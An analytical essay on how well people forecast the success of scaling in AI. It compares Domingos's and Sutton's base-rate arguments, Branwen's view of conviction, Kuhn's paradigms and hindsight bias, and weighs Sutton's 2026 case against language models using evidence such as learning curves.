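Pedro Domingos forecast that the 2020s would bring a new technique by arguing from a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in similar cases. Such an argument depends on which cases count as similar. Domingos looked at which technique had dominated each decade. Sutton examined much the same history for what kind of method had displaced what, and found that general methods with more computation had won each time.

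Sutton's version did better. His sample was no larger, since he chose four fields to illustrate his point, but he had a mechanism, the falling price of computation, whereas nothing makes a technique expire after ten years. Domingos did not hold firmly to the ten-year pattern. In August 2019 he told Axios, for *A reality check for AI hubris*, that deep learning alone could bring another 20 years of advances, although he also thought the field had become too focused on it. Perhaps the most accurate answer in the article came from Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI. He said that the data supported continuing success and that nobody could tell how far it would go.

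### Conviction

Branwen blames a lack of conviction at the other laboratories, and in *The Scaling Hypothesis* he names a few people who had it, including Moravec, Sutskever, Amodei, the neural network pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Legg fits this explanation poorly. He had long forecast general AI for about 2028, based on growing computing power, and DeepMind had Google's money, but it did not build GPT-3.

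Even the people who built large systems were unsure that scaling would keep working. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, recalled of the Dota 2 project, "We just kept waiting for the magic to run out." His colleague Wojciech Zaremba said he was very surprised that existing methods worked so well at scale, and recalled that some people at OpenAI had thought reinforcement learning might be a dead end. Several large models of 2019 and early 2020 had also made Branwen think that the curves were starting to bend, and he expected further scaling to be hard to justify by about 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 was well past that size and showed no such bend.

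OpenAI perhaps stood out less for a firm belief in scaling than for its willingness to pay for an experiment whose result it did not know. Branwen points out that OpenAI also had little to lose, because it could never have beaten DeepMind with DeepMind's own approach.

Having been right before did not help researchers much in recognizing the shift to scaling. Bengio, Hinton and LeCun were right to defend neural networks for decades while most of the field ignored them, but in 2018 all three were still looking for the next advance in something other than scaling.

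### Kuhn's paradigms

In his 1962 book on scientific revolutions, the historian Thomas Kuhn gave the best-known account of how scientists change their minds. He argued that scientists normally work within a paradigm, a shared set of methods and model solutions that also determines which problems seem worth solving. Results that do not fit accumulate until scientists lose confidence in the paradigm, and a rival appears. The two sides then struggle to settle the question because they judge by different standards.

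Parts of Kuhn's account fit this shift. Lake and OpenAI counted data differently, so the same system could look wasteful to one and economical to the other. Domingos told Axios that people on each side "think the others are crazy". *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) cites Kuhn's point that the reigning paradigm also shapes the development of new tools, and gives the long effort to make chips smaller and more parallel as an example. This is close to Hooker's hardware lottery.

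The central part of Kuhn's account does not fit scaling, which did not come out of a crisis. Deep learning was already winning when OpenAI scaled it up, and the method stayed largely the same. The data-efficiency thesis did follow Kuhn's pattern. Its advocates pointed to anomalies, such as brittleness, the need for large amounts of data and a lack of common sense, and expected a new approach to replace deep learning. Instead, work that looked like routine engineering removed many of the anomalies. Opinion also changed quickly, and OpenAI's rivals had followed it within two years.

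### Guarding against hindsight

People who know an outcome tend to remember having expected it. Branwen recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the first reaction to the GPT-3 paper was mostly disappointment, and that six months later researchers were saying they had predicted the results all along. He is partisan, but his remedy of checking what people wrote beforehand is sound.

Few of the predictions were specific. Moravec gave a date for computing power and Legg gave one for general intelligence, but neither gave a date for any particular method. Moravec thought that AI would have to wait until its hardware was cheap. This fits AlexNet, which ran in 2012 on two graphics cards that had sold for about $500 each. It does not fit GPT-3, because OpenAI spent thousands of times more than Moravec's $1,000 instead of waiting. Legg's date is still two years away. Hestness, Rosenfeld and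 Kaplan made good numerical predictions of error, but none of them predicted an ability. Branwen found that by December 2020, when GPT-3 was already public, almost no researcher would say on the record what a model ten times larger would be able to do.

Believers in scale also made wrong predictions. Branwen's forecasts from 2022 are unusually easy to check because he has annotated them. He expected the large companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models, but ChatGPT came out within six months. He calls this his most important mistake. He also expected the largest image models to become resistant to images designed to mislead them, which nobody has yet shown. But he suggested that automated theorem proving might soon improve suddenly, and two years later AlphaProof solved three Olympiad problems.

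The larger difficulty is that nobody has counted the confident minorities who were wrong. The founders of Vicarious were sure of their approach, and so were the builders of hand-written expert systems in the 1980s. Stories like backpropagation's encourage everyone whose idea has not worked yet. In an interview that Klinger and colleagues quote, Joshua Tenenbaum, one of the inventors of the character-drawing program, took heart from the decades in which backpropagation had accomplished little before it succeeded. He hoped his own work might also succeed, "but it might take another couple decades". He may be right, but someone whose idea will never work could say the same.

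### Signs available in 2018

A forecaster in 2018 needed signs that would look different if scaling were about to stall. In symbols,

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(sign | scaling continues) / P(sign | scaling stalls)

A sign helps predict whether a method will succeed only if it is much more or much less common among methods that succeed than among those that fail. Conviction is of little use, because advocates of failed methods have been just as sure of themselves. The complaint that networks are brittle and make silly mistakes was also of little use, since it was true of every network of the time, including those that soon improved.

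Learning curves were much better evidence. As a rough rule, if a straight line has held for t tenfold increases and nothing suggests that its end is near, the chance that it will hold for another x is about

t / (t + x)

Baidu's curve for images was straight from about 25 to 800 pictures per category, or 1.5 tenfold increases, so the chance that it would stay straight for one more was about 60%. By January 2020, Kaplan's team had covered 6.3 tenfold increases in the number of parameters. GPT-3 required another 2.1, which gives a chance of about 75%. It was therefore reasonable to expect a lower error from GPT-3 and also to have some doubt. Neither percentage measures how useful the larger model would be.

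Three other signs were public by the end of 2018. The largest training runs used only a few million dollars' worth of hardware, so companies could afford larger ones. GPT-1 and BERT had each set records on a wide range of language tasks with a single network, which would be unlikely if the method worked only because it suited one problem. And the proposed alternatives worked best on problems whose structure their designers had built in, such as recognising handwritten characters. Together these signs favoured scaling, but they did not justify certainty, and they did not point to in-context learning.

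### Sutton against language models

The same signs apply to a dispute that is still open, in which Sutton is now the critic. In July 2026 he and his former student Khurram Javed founded the company Oak Lab. He calls current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and wants fundamentally new ideas, according to Constantin (2026) in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he estimates that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. The founders want to build a system with a trillion parameters that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts. That is the power consumption of the human brain, a figure Brooks used against Sutton in 2019.

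Sutton's main complaint is that a language model learns what people would say, not what happens when it acts. It has no goal, so it gets no signal about whether an answer was right, and its weights do not change after training. He argues that the world is too large for anyone to teach a system everything in advance. A new employee becomes useful by learning about particular clients and colleagues, which a network with fixed weights cannot do. His precedent is AlphaZero, which learned only by playing itself and was stronger than its predecessor, AlphaGo.

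In the interview, Patel countered that human text gives a model a starting point from which it gets some answers right, and reinforcement learning can then strengthen whatever led to them. He added that models can change course within a problem when an approach fails. Sutton replied that starting from human knowledge was not wrong in principle but had always turned out badly in practice, because researchers become locked into it.

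Events since then have favoured Patel's side. 金 (2026) reports in *强化学习之父* that Sutton told a conference in China on July 17, 2026, that learning from human data had reached its limit and could not produce new knowledge. Less than three months later, OpenAI's models proved the Unique Games Conjecture. Sutton can answer that reinforcement learning is his own field and that a proof gives a model a definite goal, which is why he had told Patel that mathematics was a special case. But he would concede a lot with this answer, because those models started from human text and were not limited by it.

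| Sign | Scaling, end of 2018 | Language models with reinforcement learning, late 2026 | Sutton's alternative, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement with size or practice | Yes, in Baidu's four fields | Yes, and faster since 2024 | No published curve for the full design |
| Room to spend more | Very large | Shrinking, with budgets already in the hundreds of billions | Very large |
| One system works in many areas | Many language tasks | Language, code, mathematics and unfamiliar games, but robots only unreliably | Mostly one game at a time |

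The last column is mostly empty because Sutton's design does not exist yet. 胡 (2026) reports in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* that Sutton said he cannot build it now and that general AI may take 5, 10 or even 20 years. A forecaster who trusted the signs of 2018 would therefore bet on language models for the next few years. That bet is less one-sided than it was in 2018, because spending cannot keep growing at its current rate. Sutskever's and Sutton's doubts deserve consideration, but no more than Hinton's and LeCun's did in 2018.

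Sutton's strongest point is about learning on the job. GPT-6 Astra works out the rules of a new game by keeping notes, which may be enough for an afternoon but not for a year. A laboratory could give two copies of a model the same year of work at one company, let one only keep notes and the other also update its weights, and plot each copy's errors against hours of experience. If the copy that only kept notes stopped improving while the other continued, Sutton would be right about what is missing. To test whether human text is the wrong place to start, Oak Lab could train agents with and without it at several budgets and compare how fast they improve. It could do this now with small agents, because the comparison depends on the slope of each curve, not on which agent starts ahead.
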